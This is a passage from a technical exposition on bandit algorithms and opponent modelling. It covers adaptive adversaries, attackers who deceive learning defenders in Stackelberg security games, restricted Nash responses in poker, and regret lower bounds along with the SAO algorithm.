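- In even rounds the action that the learner has just revealed pays 0 and the other pays almost 1. (The payoff is $1 - 0.1^t$, to prevent ties.)

The learner's expected total is at most 2, no matter how long the game lasts, while one of the two actions would have earned at least $0.225\,T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is therefore at least 2,248. With fresh randomness in every round, an adversary learns nothing about the next sample from the learner's past choices, and the $\sqrt{T\log\log T}$ rate also holds against adaptive adversaries.

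### When the past stops being a guide

Ganzfried and Sun list reasons why a fitted model can be wrong about the opponent. Two of them, small samples and a wrong model form, can occur even if the opponent never changes its play. The others involve an opponent that does change, and the right remedy depends on why it changes.

The opponent may drift for reasons unrelated to the learner, as when a player improves with practice or the population of website visitors changes. In the running game, where the opponent's probability of A falls from 0.75 to 0.25 after 4,000 rounds, a learner who fits all the data keeps playing arm 1 for another 4,000 rounds, until the overall frequency of A drops below one half. It earns about 5,100, the same as playing arm 2 throughout, so its regret is about zero. But a learner who fitted only the last 400 rounds would change arms about 200 rounds after the fall and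 earn nearly 5,900. Forgetting old data works well here because the drift doesn't depend on what the learner does.

It doesn't solve the problem if the opponent reacts to the learner's policy. Consider again the opponent who plays B after arm 1 and A after arm 2. Suppose the learner has played arm 2 for 1,000 rounds, earning 0.4 each time. The data are 1,000 plays of A, the fit is perfect, and the best response is arm 1 with a predicted payoff of 0.8. The learner switches, earns 0.8 once, and then faces B in every round and earns 0.2. If it fits all the data, it takes about 1,000 rounds to change its mind, by which time it has earned about 200 instead of the 400 it would have had from arm 2. The model was accurate for a learner who plays arm 2, and it stopped applying once the learner acted on it. (Regret has the same blind spot, which policy regret is meant to repair.)

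Even a fixed opponent can cause a version of this problem in a game with many situations, because the best response may lead to situations that the data don't cover. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) fitted models to a poker program named Orange, using a million games each time. Data from games against a program that never folds led to useful counter-strategies. Data from Orange playing itself show how it normally plays, but they were of no use because Orange avoids some parts of the game when it plays itself, and the model had to fall back on a default guess for those parts.

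A learner facing an opponent that reacts can model the opponent's response to each action, instead of fitting a single strategy. *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) does this for games in which the opponent sees the learner's action before responding. The algorithm estimates the response function by kernel regression, which predicts responses to untried actions from responses to similar ones. It then estimates each action's payoff optimistically, as the highest value consistent with the confidence bounds, and updates the probabilities of all the actions as if it had observed all their payoffs. The regret is sublinear even if an adaptive adversary picks the opponent's type in each round.

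The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The learner must know its own payoff function, see the opponent's type after each round and have a bound on how sharply the response function can vary. Sessa and colleagues note that sublinear regret is impossible for arbitrary response functions. Exact best responses often jump from one reply to another when the learner's action changes slightly, and an opponent who responds this way is hard to fit into this framework.

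### Opponents who play to be mislearned

An opponent may also know that the learner is fitting a model and choose its moves to make that model wrong. Most of the research on this concerns Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower observes it and responds. In security games, the leader is a defender dividing guards among targets, and the follower is an attacker choosing a target. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling systems based on these games. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can infer them by trying various strategies and watching the responses.

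*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, here called east and west. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 if an attack on the east succeeds, 1 if an attack on the west succeeds and 0 if the attack fails.

If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard the east with probability 3/4 and the west with probability 1/4. Both targets are then worth 3/4 to the attacker, who by the usual convention breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks the east. The defender loses 1/4 on average.

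Now suppose the attacker always behaves as if the east were worth only 1. The defender learns to divide the guard equally. The attacker still attacks the east but now gains 3/2, and the defender's average loss rises to 1/2. Because the attacker never has to drop the pretence, the defender can't distinguish it from an honest attacker who values both targets equally, however much data the defender collects. An opponent who behaves well for a while and then switches would leave evidence of the switch.

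Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always maximize its payoff by making the defender learn a maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff for the defender. The defender could have computed this strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning. The model ignores payoffs during the learning phase, which is reasonable only if the defender then uses the learned strategy for a long time.

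In general Stackelberg games, the follower can gain far more. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who pick a false identity from a finite list. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) allows followers to fake any payoffs. In a version of its example, the leader gets 1 if she plays row 1 and the follower plays column 1, and 0 otherwise. If the follower plays column 1, he gets 1 when the leader plays row 2 and 0 when she plays row 1. If he plays column 2, he always gets 0.1.

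With an honest follower, the leader plays row 1 with probability 0.9, which leaves the follower just willing to play column 1. The leader earns 0.9 and the follower earns 0.1. If the follower instead behaves as if its payoff from column 2 were 0.99, the leader learns that she can play row 1 with probability only 0.01. She then earns 0.01 and the follower earns 0.99.

A follower that can answer the leader's queries however it likes can make her learn any outcome that gives her at least her maximin payoff. It does this by giving the worst response for her to every strategy except the one it wants her to choose. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can also find, in polynomial time, a consistent set of false payoffs that gets it the best such outcome, or one arbitrarily close to it.

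These attackers control all the data. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) studies an attacker who controls only part of it, against a defender who fits a model of attacker behavior by maximum likelihood. The setting resembles wildlife protection, where rangers find signs of poaching but can't tell which poacher left them. The defender knows what each target is worth to the attackers and fits one number, $\lambda$, for how rational they are as a group. The model predicts an attack on target $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U_i}$, where $U_i$ is the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it. At $\lambda = 0$ every target is equally likely to be attacked, and as $\lambda$ grows, attacks concentrate on the target with the highest expected payoff.

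The attacker can exploit this. Suppose two targets have expected payoffs of 1 and 0 under the current patrols, and rangers have recorded 100 attacks. Careless poachers made 50 of them, 30 on the better target. If a rational poacher made the other 50, all on the better target, that target's total is 80 and the fit is $\lambda = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the rational poacher instead sends 30 of its 50 attacks to the worse target, each target gets 50 and the fit is $\lambda = 0$. The rangers conclude that poachers choose at random and plan their patrols accordingly, and the rational poacher then goes back to attacking the best target.

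Nguyen, Sinha and He computed good deceptions of this kind for random games with 40 targets, averaging each result over more than 3,000 games. The deceptive attacker made the fitted $\lambda$ very small, gained substantially in the planning phase, and left the defender much worse off than honest play would have. The harm to the defender grew with the deceptive attacker's share of the attacks.

The defender can limit deception by departing from the strategy that looks optimal. In the example with two targets, Gan and colleagues suggest guarding the west with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5 whenever an equal division looks best. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally must then attack the west to keep up the pretence, and gains only about 0.5 instead of the 0.75 it would have gained by being honest. More generally, the defender can announce in advance how it will respond to each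 set of payoffs it might infer, and choose these responses knowing that the attacker may lie. In randomly generated games, this gave the defender a significantly higher payoff than ignoring the possibility of deception.

### Fitting strategies from partial observations

Poker players often don't see the cards behind an opponent's bets, so they can't estimate the opponent's strategy just by counting. In an example from Ganzfried and Sun, the learner always has a queen, and the opponent gets a king or a jack with equal probability and then makes a big or a small bet. If the learner sees only the bets and 60% of them are big, the opponent might be betting big with every king and 20% of jacks, or with every jack and 20% of kings. Both strategies fit the observed bets equally well, but the learner should fold to a big bet in the first case and call in the second.

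Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, handle hidden information by adding up the probabilities of everything that could have happened. If $\sigma$ is a candidate strategy for the opponent and $o$ is what the learner saw in one play of the game, the likelihood is

$$\Pr(o \mid \sigma) = \sum_{z} a(z)\,c(z)\,b_\sigma(z).$$

The sum runs over the complete plays $z$ that would have looked like $o$ to the learner. The three factors are the probabilities of the learner's own actions, of chance events such as the deal, and of the opponent's actions under $\sigma$. The learner adds up the logarithms of these likelihoods over all past plays and looks for the opponent strategy with the highest total. The learner also observes its own payoff, so two opponent strategies that it could never distinguish from its observations have the same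 best responses, unlike in the example with the queen.

One way to search is Strategy Library Mixture Estimation (SLME), which assumes that the opponent mixes strategies from a prepared library and fits their weights. The other is Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction (OISR), which needs no library and fits the opponent's action probabilities directly, with a prior that keeps them away from zero. OISR represents only the situations that could have arisen in the observed plays.

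Nguyen, Seo and Wang measure a fitted model $\hat\sigma$ by how much the learner loses by responding to it instead of to the true strategy $\sigma^*$:

$$R(\hat\sigma) = u(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma^*), \sigma^*) - u(\mathrm{BR}(\hat\sigma), \sigma^*),$$

where $u$ is the learner's expected payoff and BR is a best response. This regret is the loss in a single play against a known true strategy, and the benchmark is any strategy in the game, not just the best single arm. They then divide by the regret of a learner who assumes that the opponent picks every action at random. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than that assumption.

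The experiments used Leduc poker, a small game with 468 decision situations per player, and two sizes of the negotiation game Deal or No Deal. When the opponent was a mixture of library strategies, SLME scored below 0.01 once it had seen as many plays as the opponent has decision situations. Methods without a library didn't score that low even with 100 times as many plays.

When the opponent was outside the library, SLME did about as well as assuming random play, or worse, at every sample size. Its estimate maximises likelihood within the model, so in practice the best fit led to a poor response. OISR can represent any fixed strategy, and it scored between 0.021 and 0.058 with 100 plays per situation. It did less well when it had to learn during play. Over 4,680 games of Leduc against opponents outside the library, it averaged 0.49, compared with 1.6 to 3.9 for the methods that relied on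 the library and an older method that didn't. Random exploration in 10% of decisions raised OISR's average to 1.4, because exploring lost more than it gained over that many games.

All of this assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Nguyen, Seo and Wang prove that the loss from responding to OISR's model vanishes if the learner explores enough, but only against a fixed strategy. They list fitting adaptive opponents as future work. In matching pennies, an opponent who can compute the best response to the fitted model can beat OISR in the same way as they can beat simple counting.

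### Restricted Nash response

A learner can also accept that the model may be wrong and respond to it cautiously. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) shows why this is worth doing, using seven poker programs. The paper counts each program's actions, usually for 5 million hands of Texas hold'em, and computes a best response to their frequencies. It then tests each response against all seven programs and against CFR5, which plays close to an equilibrium. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750.

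| Strategy | Against its target | Worst result | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Response to A80 | +1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| Response to PsOpti4 | +137 | −231 | −129 |
| CFR5 | no target | 0 (against itself) | +56 |

A60 is a very weak program, yet it beat every response except the one designed for it. CFR5 didn't lose to any of the others, but it won only 93 from A60, while the response designed for A60 won 2,170.

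With a restricted Nash response, the learner plays an equilibrium strategy of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play any strategy. This is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at $p = 0$ and a best response to the model at $p = 1$. Values in between give a compromise between the two.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and that under the fitted model the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

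| $p$ | Learner plays | Payoff if the model is right | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | each with probability 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| between 2/3 and 8/9 | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| above 8/9 | always paper | 0.625 | 0 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the possible gain and gives up one third of the guarantee. The learner could get the same guarantee by choosing at random between the strategies in the first and last rows, but it would then earn only 0.542 if the model is right.

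Johanson and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, for any $p$ above 0, no strategy with an equal or better guarantee does better against the model. In their poker experiments, giving up a little of its winnings against the model made the learner much harder to exploit. Ganzfried and Sun find the method too pessimistic in assuming that the unrestricted part of the opponent counters the learner perfectly. They prefer to guard against strategies close to the model.

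The theorem is about winnings against the model, but the learner plays against the real opponent. In Johanson and Bowling's experiments with Orange, raising $p$ kept increasing winnings against the fitted model but eventually reduced winnings against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, a higher $p$ made the learner both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting Orange. Their alternative, data biased response, sets the restriction separately in each situation, based on how much data the learner has there.

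The guarantee also applies to one strategy at a time, and a learner who refits the model after every round keeps changing strategy. In matching pennies with $p = 0.8$, restricted Nash response tosses a fair coin while the estimated probability of heads is between 0.375 and 0.625, and always plays heads above that. An opponent who knows this can hold the estimate at the upper threshold by showing heads when the learner is tossing a coin and tails when the learner is certain to play heads. The learner then averages 0.5 per round in 62.5% of rounds and earns nothing in the rest, for a total of about 3,125 over 10,000 rounds. This is much better than the zero it earned with fictitious play, but less than the 5,000 it would have averaged by tossing a coin every round.

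## Why a learner can miss an adversarial opponent

UCB1 and ε-greedy lose to adversarial opponents because of weaknesses specific to those algorithms, which a better algorithm might avoid. But Auer and Chiang prove that one weakness affects every learner with very low regret against stochastic opponents. Such a learner can only rarely play arms that look bad, so if an opponent improves one of them, the learner may not detect the change in time.

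### A phase the learner neglects

In one example, a stochastic opponent sets the rewards of two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1/2 in every round. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. The gap between their mean rewards is 1/8, so the learner's pseudo-regret is 1/8 of the expected number of times it plays arm 2.

We now divide the game into phases, each three times as long as the one before. With a million rounds and a first phase of 1,000, there are six full phases, of 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000, 81,000 and 243,000 rounds, and an incomplete seventh. If the learner's pseudo-regret is 15, it plays arm 2 an average of 120 times, so in at least one of the six full phases it averages 20 or fewer plays of arm 2. We will assume this is the fifth phase.

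An oblivious adversary that knows the algorithm can identify the neglected phase before the game starts, because it depends on averages rather than the learner's actual draws. The adversary keeps arm 2's probability of reward at 3/8 until that phase begins, then raises it to 5/8 for the rest of the game.

In general the first phase has about $T^\alpha$ rounds, for some $\alpha < 1$, which leaves room for about $(1-\alpha)\ln T/\ln 3$ full phases. If the learner's pseudo-regret is at most $C(\ln T)^\beta$, it plays arm 2 at most $8C(\ln T)^\beta$ times on average, and in some phase the average is at most

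$$B = \frac{8C\ln 3}{1-\alpha}(\ln T)^{\beta-1}.$$

For $\beta = 1$, $B$ doesn't depend on $T$. A longer game has longer phases, but the learner needn't play arm 2 any more often in the neglected phase. Good stochastic algorithms behave like this. A version of UCB1 with regret near $\ln T/(2\Delta)$ plays arm 2 about $32\ln t$ times in the first $t$ rounds, so tripling $t$ adds only about 35 plays.

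### How much evidence each pull gives

The learner can notice the change only by playing arm 2. A payoff of 1 is 5/3 times as likely after the change as before it, and a payoff of 0 is 3/5 times as likely. If the arm is still the old one, each play favours the old probability over the new one by an average of

$$\tfrac38\ln\tfrac35 + \tfrac58\ln\tfrac53 = \tfrac14\ln\tfrac53 \approx 0.128.$$

This is the relative entropy between the two distributions, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Over 20 plays it adds up to about 2.6 nats, so a set of 20 payoffs that looks typical of the old arm is about $e^{-2.6}$, or 8%, as likely to come from the new arm as from the old one. The learner therefore has roughly an 8% chance of noticing nothing in 81,000 rounds.

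Suppose the learner plays arm 2 exactly 20 times and raises an alarm if it gets at least 10 rewards. It misses the change 8% of the time, and when nothing has changed it raises a false alarm 18% of the time. If it requires at least 13 rewards, false alarms fall to about 1%, but it misses the change almost half the time. Playing arm 2 more often would reduce both errors but would also raise the learner's regret against the stochastic opponent.

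The proof has to cover learners that play arm 2 more after a few good payoffs, so it treats the learner as having noticed once it has played arm 2 more than $4B$ times in the phase. Against the stochastic opponent this has a probability below 1/4, because the average is at most $B$. The number of times arm 2 pays also has at least an even chance of reaching its expected value, rounded down. With probability at least 1/4, then, the learner plays arm 2 at most $4B$ times and gets no unusually bad luck from it. Every such history is at least $(3/5)^{B+2}$ times as likely with the changed arm, so the learner misses the change with probability at least

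$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac35\right)^{B+2}.$$

For $\beta = 1$ this is a constant. For any $\beta < 2$, $B$ grows more slowly than $\ln T$, so the probability shrinks more slowly than any power of $T$. At $\beta = 2$, $B$ is proportional to $\ln T$, so the probability can fall like a power of $T$, fast enough to offset the size of the loss. The threshold for stochastic regret is therefore $\log^2 T$.

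### Why earlier gains don't offset the loss

A learner that plays arm 1 while arm 2 is worse builds up a lead over arm 2. In the example, the first four phases last 40,000 rounds and give a lead of 5,000. If the learner then misses the change throughout the fifth phase, it loses $81{,}000/8 = 10{,}125$ relative to arm 2. Even if it plays arm 2 in every round after that, it finishes 5,125 behind a player who always chose arm 2. If it never switches, it finishes 115,000 behind.

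Each phase is three times as long as the one before it, so whichever phase the learner neglects, the earlier phases together are less than half as long. If the phases were equally long, the lead from several earlier phases could outweigh the loss from the neglected one. More phases would help the opponent, because the learner would have fewer plays of arm 2 for each, but only about $\ln T$ phases fit when their lengths grow this fast.

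In most runs the learner notices the change. It can then move to arm 2 and finish ahead of both arms, with negative regret. An adaptive adversary can prevent this by counting the learner's plays of arm 2 in the neglected phase and returning the arm to 3/8 for the rest of the game if the count goes above $4B$. With a limit of 20 plays, the learner has by then gained about $21/8 \approx 2.6$ over arm 1. Runs in which it notices therefore have regret close to zero, apart from chance, and can't offset the regret from runs in which it doesn't. If the learner misses the change in roughly 8% of runs, its expected regret is at least about $0.08 \times 5{,}125 = 410$, compared with 15 against the stochastic opponent.

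### What the theorem rules out

Auer and Chiang's theorem concerns any learner whose pseudo-regret is at most $C(\log T)^\beta$, with $\beta < 2$, on every stochastic problem with two arms and a gap of 1/8. For any $\alpha < 1$ and $\epsilon > 0$, and for large enough $T$:

- There is an oblivious adversary against which the learner's regret is at least $T^\alpha/8 - 4\sqrt{T\log T}$, with probability at least $1/(16T^\epsilon) - 2/T^2$.
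- There is an adaptive adversary against which the learner's expected regret is at least $T^{\alpha-\epsilon}/128 - 3\sqrt{T\log T}$.

Since $\alpha$ can be as close to 1 as we like and $\epsilon$ as close to 0, the second statement rules out expected regret near $\sqrt T$ against adaptive adversaries, and even rates such as $T^{0.99}$.

The first statement rules out guarantees like that of Exp3.P, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\log(K/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$ for any $\delta$ the user chooses. With $\delta = 1/T$, such a guarantee would make a regret of $T^{0.9}$ much less likely than the theorem allows. A guarantee that holds only with some fixed probability, such as 99%, may still be possible.

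The theorem can't be extended to learners with stochastic pseudo-regret of order $\log^2 T$, because Bubeck and Slivkins had already given an algorithm, SAO, that has this rate and also keeps its adversarial regret near $\sqrt T$ with high probability. For linear bandits, *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that an extra factor of $\log T$ in the stochastic regret is unavoidable if the same algorithm is to have sublinear adversarial regret with high probability. The paper also gives an algorithm that achieves both guarantees with that extra factor.

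"Large enough $T$" hides a lot here. The proof requires

$$(\ln T)^{2-\beta} \ge \frac{64\,C\ln 3}{(1-\alpha)\epsilon}.$$

With stochastic regret of $4\ln T$, $\alpha = 3/4$ and $\epsilon = 1/8$, this means a $T$ of about $e^{9{,}000}$. The theorem is about growth rates and doesn't give the amount a practical learner would lose in 10,000 rounds. The calculation for a million rounds uses the same mechanism, but is only a rough estimate for one imagined learner.

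### Why pseudo-regret escapes the bound

Auer and Chiang also give an algorithm, SAPO, whose pseudo-regret is of order $\log T$ against stochastic opponents and $\sqrt{T\log T}$ against adversaries, including adaptive ones. This doesn't contradict their lower bound, because good runs can offset bad ones in pseudo-regret.

Suppose that, against an oblivious adversary, the learner misses the change in 8% of runs and finishes 5,125 behind arm 2. In the other 92%, it switches to arm 2 a quarter of the way through the neglected phase. By then it has lost about 2,531 of its lead of 5,000, so it finishes about 2,469 ahead. Averaged over all runs, it finishes about 1,860 ahead. Expected regret is likewise low despite the occasional large loss, which is why the theorem's statement about oblivious adversaries concerns the probability of a large loss rather than the average.

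The adaptive adversary makes the two measures come apart. When the learner misses the change, arm 2 is the best arm. When it notices, arm 2 goes back to 3/8 and arm 1 is the best. Expected regret uses the best arm in each run and comes to at least 410 or so. Pseudo-regret has to use one arm for all the runs:

- Against arm 1, the learner roughly breaks even or does better, whether or not it notices.
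- Against arm 2, it loses in 8% of runs but finishes more than 100,000 ahead in the rest.

Neither comparison gives a large pseudo-regret. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), which studies learners that choose several arms at once, cautions that Auer and Chiang's separation would apply to its own guarantee only if the benchmark, the adversary and the rates matched.

Later algorithms that combine $\log T$ and $\sqrt T$ rates, such as Tsallis-INF, have both rates proved for pseudo-regret, which averages over possible runs. This is a weaker guarantee for a learner who plays only once against an opponent that reacts, because that one run can go badly even if the average is good.

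### The price of robustness when identifying the best arm

In the Auer–Chiang construction, the learner avoids arm 2 because playing it costs reward. In best-arm identification the payoffs during play don't count. The learner plays for $T$ rounds and then names the arm it believes has the highest total, and the only thing that matters is the probability of naming the wrong one. Guarding against an adversary still has a price, as Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Best of both worlds*, prove. (The paper first appeared in 2018. The 2026 version corrects the proof of this result and adds computer-checked proofs of the main theorems.)

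Against the worst oblivious adversaries, a learner can do little better than pick arms uniformly at random. Against a stochastic opponent, this wastes plays on clearly bad arms. Better stochastic algorithms drop such arms early, but an adversary can fool them by giving the best arm low payoffs at the start.

The probability of error falls roughly like $e^{-T/H}$, where $H$ measures how hard the problem is. Number the arms from best to worst, let $\Delta_k$ be the gap of the $k$th arm, and set $\Delta_1$ equal to $\Delta_2$. There are three versions of $H$:

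$$H_{\text{SR}} = \max_k \frac{k}{\Delta_k^2}, \qquad H_{\text{BOB}} = \frac{1}{\Delta_1}\max_k \frac{k}{\Delta_k}, \qquad H_{\text{UNIF}} = \frac{K}{\Delta_1^2}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, $H_{\text{SR}}$ determines the rate for learners that can assume the opponent is stochastic, and $H_{\text{UNIF}}$ determines the rate for uniform play. $H_{\text{BOB}}$ lies between them and gives the best rate on stochastic problems for a learner that must also handle adversarial opponents.

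The proof again compares two environments. It starts from a stochastic problem in which arm 1 has mean 1/2 and arm $k$ has mean $1/2 - \Delta_k$. Let $i$ be the rank at which $k/\Delta_k$ is largest, and look at an opening period that takes up a fraction $2\Delta_1/\Delta_i$ of the game. Among the arms ranked from about $i/2$ to $i$, there must be one that the learner plays in at most a fraction $2/i$ of these rounds on average. The environments differ only in how this neglected arm pays during the opening:

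- In the stochastic environment its mean is $1/2 + \Delta_1/4$ throughout, which makes it the best arm.
- In the adversarial environment it keeps its original low mean during the opening and has mean $1/2 + \Delta_1/4$ afterwards. The opening is long enough for arm 1 to have the highest total.

The evidence that separates them is the expected number of plays of the neglected arm in the opening, times the relative entropy per play. This is at most a constant times $T/H_{\text{BOB}}$. To be almost never wrong in the stochastic environment, the learner must name the neglected arm even after a very unlucky opening. The adversary supplies an opening that looks just like that. If the learner's stochastic error is at most $\frac{1}{64}e^{-2048T/H_{\text{BOB}}}$, then its error is at least 1/16 on some fixed table of payoffs. (This requires gaps of at most 1/8 and a $T$ large enough for chance not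 to change which arm is best.)

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate the three measures for several test problems, including these:

| Problem | $H_{\text{SR}}$ | $H_{\text{BOB}}$ | $H_{\text{UNIF}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 arms, 19 of them equally bad | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 arms, the bad ones in three groups | 4,082 | 5,714 | 12,000 |
| 20 arms, 2 good and 18 bad | 5,000 | 7,692 | 50,000 |
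| 100 arms, gaps growing like $\sqrt k$ | 3,200 | 22,627 | 160,000 |

Robustness does not increase the difficulty of the first problem. In the last problem, it multiplies the difficulty by $\sqrt{K/2}$, or about 7, so a robust learner needs about 7 times as many rounds for the same confidence, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is still far fewer than uniform play needs. A simple algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of $H_{\text{BOB}}$. In each round, it plays the arm it currently ranks $k$th with probability proportional to $1/k$. Every arm keeps a reasonable chance of selection, so it also nearly matches uniform play against an adversary.

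Less is known when the arms share features, as in linear bandits. *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-stationarity* (2023) gives algorithms that handle both fixed and changing environments, but leaves the best possible combination of rates open. For changing environments alone, Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) find the optimal exponent up to constants in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits*. The exponent depends only on comparisons between neighbouring corners of the shape the arms span when plotted as points, because the best and second-best corners are always neighbours. When many arms are spaced evenly around a circle, the problem is much easier than earlier bounds suggested.

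### What no test could detect

A learner could easily detect the change in Auer and Chiang's construction if it accepted more regret. Playing arm 2 in 1% of the fifth phase's 81,000 rounds, or about 810 times, would give it over 100 nats of evidence. If the arm hadn't changed, those plays would add about 101 to the learner's regret, nearly seven times its total regret for the whole game.

Other changes can't be detected reliably however much the learner explores. Suppose an arm's mean is either 0.495 or 0.505, and the learner plays it in all 10,000 rounds. Each play gives about 0.0002 nats of evidence, for a total of 2. Any test's false-alarm and miss probabilities sum to at least $\frac12 e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the total evidence, so the sum here is at least about 7%. But confusing the two means matters little, because the arm's expected total reward differs by only 100, which is $\sqrt T$.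 The near-linear losses come from changes that the learner could have detected by playing the arm more.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* puts a number on this trade-off.

The 2008 paper considers an opponent that makes a bad arm the best for one stretch of the game and then changes it back. It measures regret against the best arm in each round, so earlier gains can't offset later losses. The product of the learner's regret without the change and its regret with the change is at least a constant times $T$, the number of rounds. The regret with the change is averaged over where the stretch might fall. For these payoffs the constant is about 0.145, so a learner with a regret of 15 over a million stable rounds has an average regret of at least about 9,700 when the change occurs. Any learner with $\log T$ regret in the stable case, such as UCB1, has regret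 of at least order $T/\log T$ when the change occurs.

A learner can also have the evidence and fail to use it. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) gives an example in which arm 1 always pays 1/2, while arm 2 pays 0 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second. The first payoff of 1 proves that arm 2 has changed. But ε-greedy ranks arms by their average payoff over the whole game, and arm 2's average doesn't reach 1/2 until the learner has seen as many ones as zeros. With a constant exploration rate, this takes about as long as the first half did. Exploring more produces ones faster in the second half, but it also produces more zeros in the first. The regret against the best arm in each round is at least $T/8$ for every exploration rate.

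Forgetting old payoffs helps only up to a point. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a version of UCB1 that uses only the most recent rounds has worst-case regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$, whatever its window length and even if the payoffs change at most once. A long window keeps misleading data for too long, and a short one makes the learner test bad arms repeatedly. Other algorithms achieve regret of about $\sqrt T$ on the same problems.

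## Testing the stochastic assumption during play

A learner can start by assuming the opponent is stochastic, keep checking whether the payoffs fit that assumption, and switch to an algorithm for adversarial opponents if they don't. The checks have to be loose enough for a stochastic opponent to pass all of them, but strict enough that an adversary who passes can't do much damage. They also have to work with few plays of the arm that looks worse, because those plays add to the learner's regret. Bubeck and Slivkins showed that this is possible with their algorithm SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal).

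### The SAO algorithm

The simplest version of SAO is for two arms and an oblivious adversary. After $t$ rounds it has two averages for each arm $i$:

- $\hat H_i$ is the average of the payoffs the learner has received from the arm.
- $\tilde H_i$ is the average over all $t$ rounds of the importance-weighted estimates that Exp3 also uses.

If the arm is stochastic, both averages estimate its mean. Against an adversary, $\tilde H_i$ still estimates $H_i$, the average reward the arm would have given if the learner had played it in every round so far. But $\hat H_i$ may not estimate $H_i$, because it gives more weight to periods when the learner played the arm often.

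Let $C = 12 \ln T$. The algorithm has three phases:

1. **Exploration.** Choose each arm with probability 1/2 until $|\tilde H_1 - \tilde H_2| \ge 24C/\sqrt t$. (There is also a minimum length of order $C^2$.) Let $\tau$ be the number of rounds this takes, and call the leading arm arm 1.
2. **Exploitation.** In round $t$, play arm 2 with probability $\tau/(2t)$ and arm 1 otherwise. After every round, check the lead of arm 1,
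$$\frac{8C}{\sqrt\tau} \le \tilde H_1 - \tilde H_2 \le \frac{40C}{\sqrt\tau},$$
and the agreement between the two averages,
$$|\tilde H_1 - \hat H_1| \le \frac{6C}{\sqrt t}, \qquad |\tilde H_2 - \hat H_2| \le \frac{6C}{\sqrt\tau}.$$
3. **Adversarial phase.** If any check fails, run Exp3.P for the rest of the game.

The estimated lead is about $24C/\sqrt\tau$ when exploration ends, so the lead check allows it to shrink to a third of that value or grow to five thirds of it. The lower limit detects when arm 2 improves, or arm 1 gets worse, by enough that arm 1 may no longer be the better arm. The upper limit detects when arm 2 becomes much worse than it looked, which matters because the learner still plays it sometimes.

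The agreement check detects an arm whose rewards are lower when the learner plays it most often. By round $10\tau$, exploration makes up a tenth of the rounds but about 30% of the learner's plays of arm 2. Therefore, if arm 2 gave lower rewards during exploration than afterwards, $\hat H_2$ is lower than $\tilde H_2$. If the arm is stochastic, the two estimates differ only by chance.

### Why passing the checks limits the damage

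Suppose an oblivious adversary has passed every check up to round $t$. The learner can't see $H_1$ or $H_2$, but with high probability $\tilde H_1$ is within $3C/\sqrt t$ of $H_1$ and $\tilde H_2$ is within $3C/\sqrt\tau$ of $H_2$. This is true for any payoff table, because the only randomness comes from the learner's choices.

The estimated lead of arm 1 is at least $8C/\sqrt\tau$, and the two errors add up to at most $6C/\sqrt\tau$. Arm 1 is therefore really ahead, and the learner's regret so far is its shortfall against arm 1. That shortfall comes from two sources:

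- When the learner plays arm 1, it earns $\hat H_1$ on average. The agreement check keeps this within $6C/\sqrt t$ of $\tilde H_1$, which is itself within $3C/\sqrt t$ of $H_1$. The shortfall is at most $9C/\sqrt t$ per play, or $9C\sqrt t$ in total.
- When it plays arm 2, it earns $\hat H_2$ on average. This is at most $6C/\sqrt\tau$ below $\tilde H_2$, which is at most $40C/\sqrt\tau$ below $\tilde H_1$, which is at most $3C/\sqrt t$ above $H_1$ or below it. The shortfall is at most $49C/\sqrt\tau$ per play. There are at most about $\tau\log T$ such plays, so the total is of order $C\sqrt\tau\log T$.

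The adversary can therefore add only about $\sqrt T\log^2 T$ to the learner's regret while passing the checks. The comparison works because $\tilde H_1$ estimates the reward the learner could have received from arm 1, and $\hat H_1$ is the reward it did receive. If the adversary makes these differ by much, the learner detects the difference.

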